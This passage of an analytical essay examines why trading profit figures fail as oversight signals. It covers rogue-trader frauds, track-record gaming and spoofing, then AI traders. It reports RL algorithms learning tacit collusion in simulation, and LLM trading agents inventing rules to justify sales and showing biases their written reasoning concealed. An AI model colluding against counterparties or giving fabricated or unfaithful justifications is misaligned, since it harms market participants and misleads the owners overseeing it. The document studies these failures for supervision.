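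| Case | What the figure showed | What was true | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Profits | A loss of £827 million, later £927 million | More than two years | Colleagues found the account after Leeson left |
| Allfirst | Rising revenue and losses within the limit | A loss of $691 million | About five years | Calls to the supposed counterparties |
| Société Générale | A €43 million profit for 2007 | A hidden profit of about €1.5 billion, then a €6.4 billion loss | Two and a half years | A capital calculation, then a call to a supposed counterparty |
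| JPMorgan | A $719 million loss for the first quarter of 2012 | About $1.2 billion at midpoint prices | Three to four months | Collateral disputes, then recorded phone calls |
| Infinity Q | About $3 billion in assets | Values more than $1 billion too high | About four years | An SEC investigation |

In each case the supervised person could influence an input to the valuation. Leeson controlled the list of trades, while Kerviel could enter false trades and adjustments. Rusnak could change trades and prices, and Velissaris could change the pricing model and the contract terms. JPMorgan's traders could choose a mark within a range. The signal therefore lacked the fourth property, being hard for the supervised person to alter.

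That failure made the other properties much less useful. The figures still arrived promptly, but the losses went undetected for months or years. Statistical tests on daily results cannot find a loss that somebody has removed from them. Concealment also tends to make losses grow, because a trader who hides a loss has a reason to bet more to win it back. Rusnak's hidden loss was $89.8 million at the end of 1999 and more than seven times that two years later.

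Like the Basel test, daily profit-and-loss attribution can miss a fictitious trade that stays in the book overnight, because market moves explain its result as they would a real trade's.

All the firms except Barings had staff or outside services whose job was to check values, but the checkers often got their information from the person they were checking. Société Générale's staff asked Kerviel to explain his own trades and accepted forged e-mails as evidence. Allfirst's risk staff used Rusnak's rates, and Infinity Q's auditor used Velissaris's documents. An independent reporting line does little good without an independent source for the trades, the contract terms and the prices. Where outside evidence gives only a range of values, someone other than the trader must choose the value within it, preferably by the same rule every day.

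A reported profit can also weaken the checks on it. Allfirst's back-office staff thought managers favoured traders because the traders made the money. Rusnak's reported profits were fictitious, but when the staff questioned his trades in February 2002, his supervisor warned that losing such a profitable trader would mean job cuts in their department.

### Whether such cases are rare, and whether controls have improved

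One could object that these are a handful of cases among many thousands of traders, and that firms have since separated trading from control. There is some evidence that such fraud is rare. After finding Kerviel's fraud, Société Générale searched its equity, fixed income, currency and commodity trading worldwide for the same techniques and warning signs, and found no other case. This is more reassuring about those techniques than about methods that nobody has yet identified.

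Counts of known cases are also biased downwards, because a trader who hides a loss and wins the money back may never be caught. Rusnak apparently recovered some money in late 1999 and reduced his false options for a few months. If the yen had moved in his favour for longer, his fraud might never have been discovered.

Banks have a mixed record of improving their controls. A year after Allfirst, they had taken few concrete steps on the main recommendations, according to *Rusnak lessons still unheeded*. Société Générale separated its traders from its control staff, but the accounting firm PwC found that the control staff had too few resources for the amount of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. JPMorgan misstated a quarter's results despite independent price checks, although it found and corrected the marks within months.

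Infinity Q is the most recent of these cases, and its separation of duties was especially weak. The SEC (2022) filed a separate complaint alleging negligence by the firm's former head of risk, operations and compliance, who had also sat on its valuation committee. The agency said in its announcement that he had failed to respond properly to multiple red flags (SEC). Velissaris was sentenced to 15 years in prison and ordered to repay about $126 million, according to a regulator's statement that Mondo Visione reposted.

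His case shows that a fund could claim independent valuation for years without having it. His firm was small, so the case does not show that large banks have failed to improve. The Two Sigma case, settled in 2025, provides little evidence about false valuations because the firm's profit figure was accurate.

Separating duties probably works better at large banks now, but it is expensive for small operations. The investigators at Allfirst concluded that a small trading desk cannot earn enough to pay for the controls it needs. Allfirst budgeted only $1 million to $2 million a year in revenue from all its currency trading. Even at the higher figure, the loss equaled about 345 years of revenue, so running such a desk without proper controls would be worthwhile only if frauds of that size were extremely rare.

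## Harm that an accurate figure leaves out

A firm could check every trade and price and still miss some of the harm its traders do, because a correct profit figure counts only what has already happened to the firm's own money. It leaves out future losses and losses to outsiders. The total can also look good when one client has lost money, if another client has gained more.

### Losses that have not happened yet

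Suppose a strategy has a 99% chance each month of gaining 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Its expected return is 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100%, or −0.01% a month, yet it has about a 70% chance (0.99³⁶) of going three years without a losing month.

| Length of record | Chance of no losing month | Total gain in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | 13% |
| 3 years | 70% | 43% |
| 5 years | 55% | 82% |
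| 10 years | 30% | 230% |

Every monthly result in such a record is correct. The drawdown and CUSUM tests described earlier would raise no alarm, because the results never fall short of what the manager expects.

A spotless record is also weak evidence that the strategy is safe. Suppose one manager in five takes this bet and the other four earn their 1% a month without any such risk. Three clean years then reduce the chance that a given manager is taking the bet only from 20% to about 15%. Ruling out a 1% monthly chance of ruin with 95% confidence would take 299 clean months, almost 25 years. Lo (2001) similarly calculates in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* that estimating a 5% annual probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data.

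In real markets, people usually make this kind of bet by selling options. A put is an option to sell at a fixed price, the strike price, so it insures against a fall. The seller collects a premium and pays out if the price drops far enough. Lo described a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that only sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at strike prices about 7% below the market. He then calculated what it would have earned at actual prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

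| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The fund made its money by selling puts on the index. In its first trade, on 20 December 1991, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 puts with a strike price of 360 for $4.625 each. Each contract covers 100 units of the index, so the fund collected about $1.06 million on its $10 million of capital. Four weeks later the index had risen and the puts cost only $1.125 to buy back, which gave the fund a profit of $805,000, or 8.1%. If the index had fallen 20% by the time the puts expired in March, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million and lost all its capital. US share prices fell by about that much on a single day in October 1987.

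Daily marking provides some protection. The fund must value the puts it has sold at what it would cost to buy them back, so it can't report the premium as profit on the day of the sale. The figure also worsens before any payout is due. In October 1992 the fund lost 2.8% because its puts had become more expensive, even though the index was still above their strike price. But the mark reflects only the market's current estimate of what a crash would cost, weighted by its probability. As long as no crash comes, the puts lose value and the fund reports a profit.

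The earlier statistical tests would have given mostly favourable results. With eight years of data the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.35, so a ratio of 1.94 is more than five standard errors above zero. The drawdown limit of Rej and colleagues does better. For a strategy with this ratio and volatility, the 5% limit is a drawdown of about 15%, which the fund exceeded in August 1998, more than six and a half years after it started. It lost another 16.2% in September. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November and finished the year up 87.3%, so a manager who had ignored the alarm would have felt vindicated.

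The economics blog Econbrowser describes how the fund uses its proceeds to make ever larger bets, and concludes that its guaranteed long-run return is −100%. That is right for a seller who keeps betting at this scale, but selling insurance can be a sound business. Lo points out that reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) take this type of risk. They know how large the losses might be and set capital aside for them. A supervisor can't tell from an insurer's profit in a year without disasters whether it has set enough aside.

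A supervisor who can see the positions has a much better check than the track record. She can ask product control to revalue the whole book as if the index had fallen 20%, to see how much the fund would lose. For Capital Decimation Partners, this check would have shown on the first day that the fund would lose everything in such a fall.

Lo designed his second invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, to defeat that check. It sells no options, but in each of 500 stocks it copies the results of having sold a put by buying more as the price falls and selling as it rises. In one stock priced at $40, the fund starts with 7,057 shares, worth about $282,000. It holds 33,013 shares when the price drops to $36.50 in the third week, and 5,843 when the price recovers to $39.875. To an investor reading the weekly positions, this looks like an ordinary strategy of buying on dips.

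The put that the fund is copying covers 10 million shares at a strike price of $25 and runs for two years. If the share were at $20 when the put expired, the fund would lose about $50 million on it. In return, the fund would earn roughly $14,700, the value of the put implied by Lo's figures. Revaluing the first week's position for a 50% price fall would show a loss of only about $141,000, because the danger comes from shares that the fund hasn't bought yet. The supervisor therefore has to test the trading rule itself on many possible price paths. She can at least do this with an algorithm, if the firm gives her the code.

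Past results can also overstate how much diversification across strategies protects against losses. Lo considers two funds whose returns are unrelated in normal months but share the same large shock in one month out of 1,000. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's ordinary returns, their measured correlation is less than 1%, but it rises to about 91% during the shock. A supervisor who calculated her total risk from past correlations would treat the strategies as almost independent, and then see them fail together.

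These examples are constructed, so they prove only that a ruinous strategy can have a good record. Lo also gives some evidence from real funds. In monthly data from 1996 to 1999, an index of hedge funds that invest in emerging-market shares rose by about 0.16% for every 1% rise in the S&P 500, but fell by 1.49% for every 1% fall. Someone who had seen the index only in rising markets would have thought it almost unrelated to American shares. The data cover less than four years and include the Russian default of 1998, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

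### Copying a skilled manager's record

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) turns Lo's example into a general result about what a track record can prove. It shows that a manager with no skill can reproduce any skilled manager's returns for a while, without knowing how the skilled manager earns them.

The method uses a simple option that pays $1 if the market falls below a set level and nothing otherwise. Suppose an unskilled manager runs a $100 million fund and wants to beat a safe investment by 10% this year. He does the following:

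1. He sets the level so that the option costs about 9.1 cents.
2. He sells 110 million of them, which brings in $10 million.
3. He puts the resulting $110 million in the safe investment.

If the market stays above the level, he beats the safe return by exactly 10%. If it falls below, he owes $110 million and the fund loses everything.

At a fair price, the chance of a payout is at most 9.1%, so the fund has at least a 1/1.1, or 90.9%, chance of surviving the year. In general, the chance of copying a record is at least 1 divided by the record's total growth above the safe return. Ten years at 10% multiplies the money by 2.59, so the chance of copying that record is at least 38.6%.

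More frequent reporting doesn't change this result, because the formula depends only on total growth. A manager who had to report daily could sell a much smaller set of options each day and have the same chance of lasting the year.

Foster and Young also calculated what the unskilled manager earns. Hedge funds have commonly charged 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits above some benchmark. On a $100 million fund with a safe return of 5%, the unskilled manager can expect to earn over $40 million in fees in ten years, compared with over $80 million for the skilled manager he imitates. Delaying the 20% until the end of the decade doesn't deter him much. The fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving to make the final payment of $43.3 million, so that payment is worth about $16.7 million to him on average. He also collects the 2% every year until a crash.

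Making managers pay for a crash drives away skilled managers as well as unskilled ones. Suppose investors demand a $10 million deposit that they will keep if the fund fails. An unskilled manager has a 61.4% chance of losing it over ten years. A skilled manager will never lose it, but he can't invest it at his usual 10% above the safe return, which costs him $15.9 million in forgone profit. For either manager, the contract is worth signing only if the ten-year fees exceed $15.9 million, so a deposit large enough to deter the unskilled manager also deters the skilled one.

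The result rests on strong assumptions. Foster and Young define a skilled manager as one who earns his excess return with certainty, and the deposit argument assumes that managers care only about average earnings. Many people would not risk their career on a 61% chance of failure. Foster and Young reply that a manager can spread the risk by running several such funds under separate names, but that would suit a determined fraudster better than an ordinary manager with a reputation to protect. It makes little difference to investors, though, whether the manager is cheating or only believes he can outguess the market.

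The most important assumption is that investors see only returns. Foster and Young concede that the simple version of the trick might not fool an auditor who found it, although a manager could disguise it. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on past returns alone, and that pay reforms need to come with disclosure of positions and strategies. A bank's product control department already has the positions, and its daily attribution would record the gain as income from options sold. Supervisors inside a trading firm are therefore much better placed than outside investors to detect the trick, because they have information beyond the returns.

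### Losses that arrive late

With assets that seldom trade, the loss may already have happened and still not appear in full. The evening's value then rests on old deals, or on estimates that people adjust gradually, and nobody needs to be dishonest for this to happen. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, describe the effect with a weighted average:

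reported return this month = θ₀ × true return this month + θ₁ × true return last month + θ₂ × true return the month before

The weights add up to 1, so every gain or loss eventually reaches the record in full. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a true loss of 10% in March appears as 5% in March, 3% in April and 2% in May. A firm that stops a strategy at a 7% loss would act at the end of April, although the loss passed the limit in March.

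Smoothing doesn't change the average return, but it makes returns look less variable. The reported standard deviation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of θ₀² + θ₁² + θ₂², which is 0.62 with these weights. A true Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore appears as 1.62. Someone comparing this strategy with one in listed shares that has the same true ratio would wrongly conclude that the illiquid one was much better.

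Smoothing makes consecutive monthly returns correlated, because each reported return includes part of the previous month's true return. With these weights, the correlation is 0.55 even when the true returns are uncorrelated. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov use such patterns to estimate the weights and correct the Sharpe ratio. They conclude that illiquid holdings and smoothed returns are the most likely source of the serial correlation in hedge fund results. The correction needs a fairly long record, and it can't show whether a valuer honestly relied on old prices or a manager deliberately spread out losses.

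### Two Sigma and the loss inside a good total

The SEC's case against Two Sigma, settled in January 2025, shows how a larger gain can hide a loss. The investment firm uses computer models to forecast how securities will perform and trades on those forecasts for clients. According to the SEC's order, a modeller changed the parameters of 14 live models without approval between November 2021 and August 2023. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they would have otherwise, and others earned about $165 million less.

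Overall, clients gained at least $235 million from the changes. The profit figures were accurate for every fund, and a supervisor watching the firm's total would have had no reason to complain. But the funds that lost money did not have the same investors as the funds that gained, so the gains did not compensate the investors who lost. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million in addition to its $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025).

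The CFA Institute gave the period as nearly four years. That seems to be how long the firm left the weakness in place after employees noticed it, since the unauthorised changes lasted about 21 months.

In September 2025 the SEC charged the modeller with fraud, and federal prosecutors announced criminal charges the same day. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that he presented his models as producing unique forecasts, when his secret changes had made them largely replicate the forecasts of other models at the firm. It also alleges that he received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result. A court would still have to test these allegations.

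Copied forecasts are harmful even if they are good. Suppose a firm gives equal weight to ten models with independent results and the same expected profit. If five of them secretly produce the same forecast, half the money depends on a single forecast. The expected profit doesn't change, but the standard deviation of the results rises by 73%. Some funds may do much better than intended and others much worse, depending on luck, which is at least consistent with the gains and losses in the SEC's order.

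Looking at each fund separately would not have helped much. A shortfall of $165 million over 21 months is about $94 million a year. Suppose the affected funds held $10 billion in total, with an annual standard deviation of 8%, though the real numbers may be quite different. Their annual results would then typically vary by $800 million, and the shortfall would lower their Sharpe ratio by only about 0.12. By the formula used earlier, the firm would need more than 400 years of results to detect it.

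Comparing each live model with a second copy running the approved parameters would have been far more sensitive, because both copies would have faced the same market and most of the noise would have cancelled out. An even simpler check, comparing the live parameters with the approved ones every night, could have caught the first change within a day, whatever its effect on profits. According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma eventually discovered the changes by monitoring the database that held the parameters.

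### Profit at other people's expense

Some trading makes money by harming others. In spoofing, for example, a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing large orders that he intends to cancel. Spoofing is illegal in the United States and the EU.

Suppose a trader wants to sell 10,000 shares when the price is $50. He places orders to buy 200,000 shares slightly below that price. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their bids to $50.05. He sells his 10,000 shares to them and cancels his purchase orders, and the price falls back to $50. He has made an extra $500 at his buyers' expense.

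The $500 is real and raises his daily profit. Product control's attribution would show it as a good result on new trades, as if he had sold at a good moment. Cancelled orders never become trades, so they never enter the profit and loss calculation. A supervisor can find the spoofing only in the record of orders, by looking for traders who regularly cancel large orders on one side of the market just after trading on the other.

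The harm can also be accidental. Knight's faulty router moved the prices that other investors paid, and the firm's $460 million loss did not include theirs. When outsiders' losses do reach a firm's accounts, it is usually through a fine or a settlement. Two Sigma's penalties came 17 months after the changes had stopped.

### Learning algorithms that stop competing

A more recent concern is that trading algorithms could learn to compete less with one another without being designed to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this in a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their algorithms use reinforcement learning, so they learn from the profits of their own past actions. Nasdaq already uses this technique in an order type that the SEC has approved.

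Each round of the simulation involves a new asset. Two informed speculators know its true value. The other participants are a noise trader who buys or sells at random, a group of investors who respond to the price but ignore news, and a market-maker who sets the price after seeing the total order flow. The speculators profit from the gap between the price and the true value, but buying more of an undervalued asset raises its price and narrows that gap.

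The table applies the paper's formulas for competing and fully cooperating speculators to an asset worth $1 more than expected. It assumes that every 14,400 shares bought raise the price by $1, and it leaves out the noise trader.

| Behaviour | Shares bought by A and B | Rise in price | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,800 and 4,800 | $0.67 | $1,600 and $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 3,600 and 3,600 | $0.50 | $1,800 and $1,800 |
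| A competes while B holds back | 5,400 and 3,600 | $0.63 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

When both speculators hold back, each earns 12.5% more at the expense of those on the other side of their trades, and the price ends up further from the asset's true value. But each can earn even more by buying more while the other holds back, so the arrangement should collapse unless something discourages cheating.

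Dou and colleagues replaced the two speculators with separate algorithms that use a method called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimated values, with one entry for every combination of situation and order size. In the basic version the situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value, and there are 15 possible order sizes, which makes 46,500 entries in all. After every round the algorithm updates one entry:

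new estimate = 99% of old estimate + 1% of (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

At first the algorithms choose their orders at random. Over time they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. They can't communicate, and they have no information that a rival exists.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions, and a session ended only when neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row. Dou and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale where 0 is the profit from full competition and 1 is the profit from perfect cooperation. Average profits were between 0 and 1 at every level of noise they tried. Profits were highest when the noise trader's orders were very small or very large, and the causes were different in the two cases.

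In quiet markets, the algorithms learned to keep their orders small under something like a threat. Both begin by trading aggressively, because large orders earn the most against a rival that is choosing at random, and profits fall as they compete. Through occasional random experiments, they then find that small orders earn more after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. Both settle on small orders, which keep price moves moderate and sustain the pattern. After a large price move, both still find large orders best, so cheating sets off a period of aggressive trading that costs the cheater money. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and it works only if each algorithm can tell fairly clearly from the price what its rival did.

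In noisy markets the price reveals too little for that, and the algorithms' restraint comes from a learning error. If an algorithm places a large order and the noise trader happens to trade in the same direction, the algorithm takes a heavy loss. It then lowers its estimate for large orders so far that it stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. If a large order does well by chance, the algorithm repeats it until the estimate comes back down. Because only overestimates are corrected, the algorithms gradually stop placing large orders. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

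Under both mechanisms, market conditions were worse for everyone else when the speculators held back more. Trades moved prices more, and prices contained less information about true values. Each speculator's own supervisor sees only a benefit, because the daily figure is higher than it would be under competition. A firm that tried several algorithms and kept the most profitable would tend to select the ones that had learned to hold back.

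### How seriously to take the simulations

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding requires a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. "How can you have wrongdoing without intent?" he asks. He has a point about the word. Dou and colleagues themselves say that such behaviour falls outside current enforcement of competition law, and they concede that the learning error may not count as collusion under the definition in earlier work on algorithms that set retail prices. But the objection has little bearing on the harm, because the people on the other side of the trades lose the same money whether or not anybody agreed to take it.

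A more serious doubt is whether the result would hold in a real market. The learning error makes each algorithm trade less profitably than it could, given what the other is doing. A competitor with a better algorithm could place the large orders that the others have abandoned and take the profit, so the error seems unlikely to last where firms invest heavily in improving their software. Price-trigger behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a firm that breaks the pattern earns less afterwards, but it requires quiet markets and few competitors.

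The algorithms also learn slowly. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during American trading hours, the fastest would take about three and a half years and the slowest more than 8,000. Dou and colleagues answer that firms normally train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them. That solves the speed problem, but a firm's simulator would not normally contain its rivals' algorithms, and it isn't clear that the restraint an algorithm learned against a copy of itself would carry over to other algorithms.

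Dou and colleagues tried many variations. Their results held when the market-maker also used Q-learning, and across a broad range of learning rates. Giving the algorithms more information about past rounds strengthened the price-trigger behaviour. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit the paper. But the paper is evidence about a model with two traders, and it doesn't show that algorithms in real markets behave this way today.

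If they did, a single firm would have trouble finding out. In the simulations, Dou and colleagues could classify each session by how the algorithms reacted to a disturbance, because they controlled both traders. A firm sees only its own orders and the market price. An algorithm that places small orders because it has learned to avoid competition looks much like one that places small orders to limit its trading costs. An exchange or regulator would be better placed to investigate, since it can see all the firms' orders, but it would need access to their algorithms to run the same test.

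## AI agents given money and a profit figure

The simulated speculators that learned to hold back had only their own profits to guide them. An agent built on a language model also has its owner's instructions. It reads prices and news as text, writes out its reasoning and then places an order. Its owner can check the balance and also read the agent's explanation of each trade. Several recent projects recorded both, and the explanations revealed faults that the balance could not.

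### Why an agent sold

DX Terminal Pro was a 21-day event in which AI agents traded their users' money. Each of 3,505 users put ETH, a cryptocurrency, into a vault, which is an account controlled by a program on a public blockchain. One agent per vault then traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose prices depend mostly on attention. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the event, which their own company organised, in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*.

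Users set five sliders, such as trade size and holding style, and wrote a strategy in plain words. They could pause the agent or withdraw unspent ETH, but they couldn't choose the trades. Every four or five minutes, each agent chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. All the agents ran on the same version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

The balance was a quick signal that was hard for an agent to falsify, but it was mostly discouraging. Every purchase or sale cost 2.3% in fees, so a token had to rise by about 4.8% before an agent could sell it at a profit. Even in the most successful group of active users in the analysis, the 87 people who used the controls but never the chat, only 41% finished in profit.

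A user who finished with a loss could not tell from the balance whether the strategy, the model, the fees or the market had caused it. The company could investigate because it had stored a linked record of every decision, containing the user's settings, the text sent to the model, the model's reasoning, the order, the result of the automatic checks and the completed trade.

In tests before the launch, these records showed agents justifying sales with rules nobody had written, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Invented rules appeared in 57% of sell decisions. The company removed wording that sounded like law, told the agents to treat earlier decisions as context, not precedent, and forbade invented thresholds. The share fell to 3%. The balance doesn't reliably show this fault, because a sale made for an invented reason still looks good if the price then falls.

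Both percentages come from the tests, and another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the labelling. They are decent evidence that the new wording worked in testing, but they don't measure how often the live agents invented rules.

The same tests exposed several other faults that looked like ordinary bad trading from outside.

| What an observer would see | What the record showed | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
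| Agents kept their cash while prices moved | They had read about the fee before anything else, and 32.5% of decisions to do nothing rested mainly on it | Below 10% |
| Agents on the highest activity setting traded less often than those on the middle one (8.3% against 10.7% of decisions) | The model treated a suggested minimum of inaction as a target | Trading rose with each setting |
| Agents sent 4,938 sell orders for one crashing token within three hours | They had missed that its holders were due compensation | Share of money invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |

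The fee problem came from the order of the instructions. When the sentence about fees was in the eighth paragraph, 3% of the agents' explanations mentioned it. After the company moved the sentence to the first paragraph, 74% did.

An agent's written reasoning is also incomplete evidence. In a separate experiment, the company rebuilt live trading situations and swapped the tokens' names, using 383 names across 18,560 calls to AI models. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when they cited market data in their explanations. Someone reading those explanations would have missed the bias, which the company found only by swapping the names.

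The company left the instructions unchanged during the live event. Users who specified exit conditions or changes to settings finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who only asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Users were not randomly assigned to these groups, and people who write precise instructions may also choose better strategies.

The agents also tended to act together. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour, but each owner's balance showed only one ordinary purchase. Agents that buy together may also sell together. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes.

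### Faults that have not cost anything yet

Some faults don't affect the balance until much later. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes several in a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live prices but no real money. Zhang, the paper's first author, is the agent's only operator.

Each AllPath strategy is a file with a thesis and a list of rules, such as selling everything if a share falls below $170. Ordinary software, not an AI model, checks the rules against live prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Each night the AI agent reviews the day and may propose changes to the strategies.

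For several days the software did not monitor any of the four live strategies, because their status was still "draft". Their stop-losses, the rules that sell a position after a set fall, would not have worked. Every page displayed the strategies normally, and Zhang found the problem by hand. The profit figure couldn't have revealed it, because a missing stop-loss doesn't affect profit until the price falls far enough to trigger it. Zhang's remedy was a permanent "not monitored" label.

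In another incident, the broker's system replied to an order without an order number, and AllPath recorded the order as submitted. Five rules that could each fire only once were used up on trades that never happened. Zhang noticed this while reading the journal. A trading firm would normally catch such an error by reconciling its records with the broker's.

One such fault was in the agent's strategy for Nvidia shares, which allowed more purchases while the position was below "12", meaning 12% of the portfolio. The software measured positions as decimals, so it treated the limit as 1,200%, and the cap had no effect. The agent found the mismatch in its nightly review and proposed a correction, which Zhang approved.

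For the first two and a half weeks, every such change needed Zhang's approval. The agent made six proposals, and Zhang rejected two that had passed every automatic check. In both cases, prices had risen above the levels at which the agent had planned to buy, and it wanted to buy near the current price. Zhang thought semiconductor shares were in a temporary upswing and preferred to wait. The evidence doesn't show whether the vetoes saved money, and Zhang recorded the reasons only afterwards.

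For the next five weeks, the agent's proposals took effect automatically if they passed the checks, and 56 did. They included 19 new rules, of which Zhang later removed 11, typically after eight days. Zhang says a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong. Zhang was still reviewing rules, but after they took effect. Under the earlier arrangement, Zhang had typically decided within nine hours, before a change took effect.

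### Records too short to show skill

Zhang gives no return for the 7.5 weeks and argues that the period is too short to support a claim about performance, good or bad. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated over 7.5 weeks is about 2.6, so an excellent strategy and a losing one could easily produce the same result.

Most live tests of AI traders have this problem, including those that rank the models by return. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models that traded in three markets with identical tools and instructions and no human help. The share tests ran from 1 October to 7 November 2025, and the cryptocurrency test covered the first two weeks of November. The last column below is calculated from the length of each test.

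| Market | Trading days | Worst and best agent | Market index or index fund | Standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | 28 | −0.06%, +9.56% | +1.87% | 3.0 |
| Chinese shares | about 22 | −3.86%, +1.31% | +1.65% | 3.4 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 14 | −18.63%, −12.18% | −14.30% | 5.1 |

MiniMax-M2 had the best result in the US test, a gain of 9.56% over 28 trading days. Its returns had an annual standard deviation of about 25%, or about 8.5% over that period, so the gain was only slightly more than one standard deviation above zero. The best of six agents with no skill could easily do as well by luck.

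Fan and colleagues conclude that general intelligence doesn't automatically make a model a good trader, and that controlling risk is the key to doing well across markets. The first conclusion is plausible, since no agent beat the Chinese index and only one beat the cryptocurrency index. The evidence for the second comes from one short period per market, and MiniMax-M2, their main example of good risk control, fell slightly behind the index in the cryptocurrency test.

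The logs give more detail on individual decisions. On 10 October, when the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek found news of threatened US tariffs on China and cut its technology shares from about 99% of the portfolio to 70%. Although this is only one decision, a reader can judge it on its merits, and it helps explain why the model finished second in the US test.

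Agents have not done much better in longer tests. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) summarizes a four-month benchmark on large American shares in which most agents did worse than buying and holding. Even over four months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.7.

By the earlier formula, distinguishing a Sharpe ratio of 1 from 0 takes about six years. The developer will almost certainly have replaced the model by then, so a supervisor may never learn from profits alone whether a particular AI trader has any skill.

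### Loss limits outside the model

A loss limit can protect the owner even when it's unclear whether the agent has skill, as long as the agent can't ignore or reinterpret the limit. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found none that limited losses with a fixed rule. Six had partial measures. For example, one design becomes more cautious after its results decline but has no set level at which it must stop.

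Seven of the 15 have published their code, and none of those releases enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a drawdown limit outside the language model. The popular TradingAgents program has a stop-loss field, but the model fills it in as part of its report. FinAgent includes a stop-loss strategy that its trading process never uses. The QuantAgent paper describes a stop-loss that is missing from the code.

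These are research prototypes, and none of the code can send an order to a broker. The missing loss limit matters when someone connects such a program to a real account, and a US broker's order checks under the market access rule would not supply one. According to the same paper, Robinhood, an American broker for private investors, had more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading by September 2026.

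The paper also reports a simulation of how loss limits work when many agents hold the same share. Three language models chose how to trade in a range of market situations, and 400 simulated agents followed those choices. In one test, an outside seller pushed the price down by 9.2%. Agents that followed DeepSeek's choices sold as the price fell, deepening the drop to 17.3%.

| Rule when an agent has lost 3% | Effect in the simulation |
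|---|---|
| Stop trading and keep the shares | The fall stayed at 9.2%, as if there were no agents |
| Sell the shares (an ordinary stop-loss) | The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks |

The first forced sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses. Khandani and Lo suspected a similar chain of forced sales among hedge funds in August 2007.

Stopping without selling leaves the owner exposed if the price keeps falling. In most of the simulations a share was always worth $100, so holding on was bound to pay off. But in a test where the true value dropped by 8%, the agents' own sales pushed the price well below the new value, and their owners still did worse than people who held on. The simulated market was thin and had only one stock, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two rules.

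AllPath has a drawdown limit, but reaching it does not stop trading. If the account falls too far from its peak, the agent's changes to its strategies need human approval again until someone resets the limit. The account never reached the limit during the 7.5 weeks, so nobody knows how well it would work. DX Terminal Pro had firm limits on trade size and price slippage, but these did not cap the total loss.

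### Whose profit it is

The people who bear the losses may not own the balance an agent manages. Yu and colleagues studied blockchain projects that present AI agents as investment managers. Many of these projects raised money by selling their own token to the public. The people who bought the token then have a separate profit figure from the project's treasury, its pool of invested money.

At the end of February 2026, the treasuries of 11 such projects were $34.3 million in profit, while the 925,323 wallets holding their tokens had lost $191.7 million. Treasuries could profit while buyers lost because the treasuries held other tokens and buyers held the projects' own. Eliza, the best-known project, had a treasury worth at most $23 million when its own tokens were worth up to $2.7 billion. Buyers' results therefore depended almost entirely on demand for the token, and good trading by the agent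 could help them very little.

Both figures need care. About $166 million of the net loss comes from a single project, Aiccelerate DAO, which had only 9,982 of the wallets. (This estimate multiplies each project's average loss by its number of wallets.) Yu and colleagues worked from daily balances, so a token received for free counts as a purchase at that day's price. A founder who was given tokens and kept them through the crash would appear to have lost a large amount. One Aiccelerate wallet shows a loss of $56.7 million. The median results are harder to distort, and in all 11 projects the median holder lost money or broke even.

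The treasury profits are uncertain because the agents mostly held small, thinly traded tokens, which are hard to sell at the mark.

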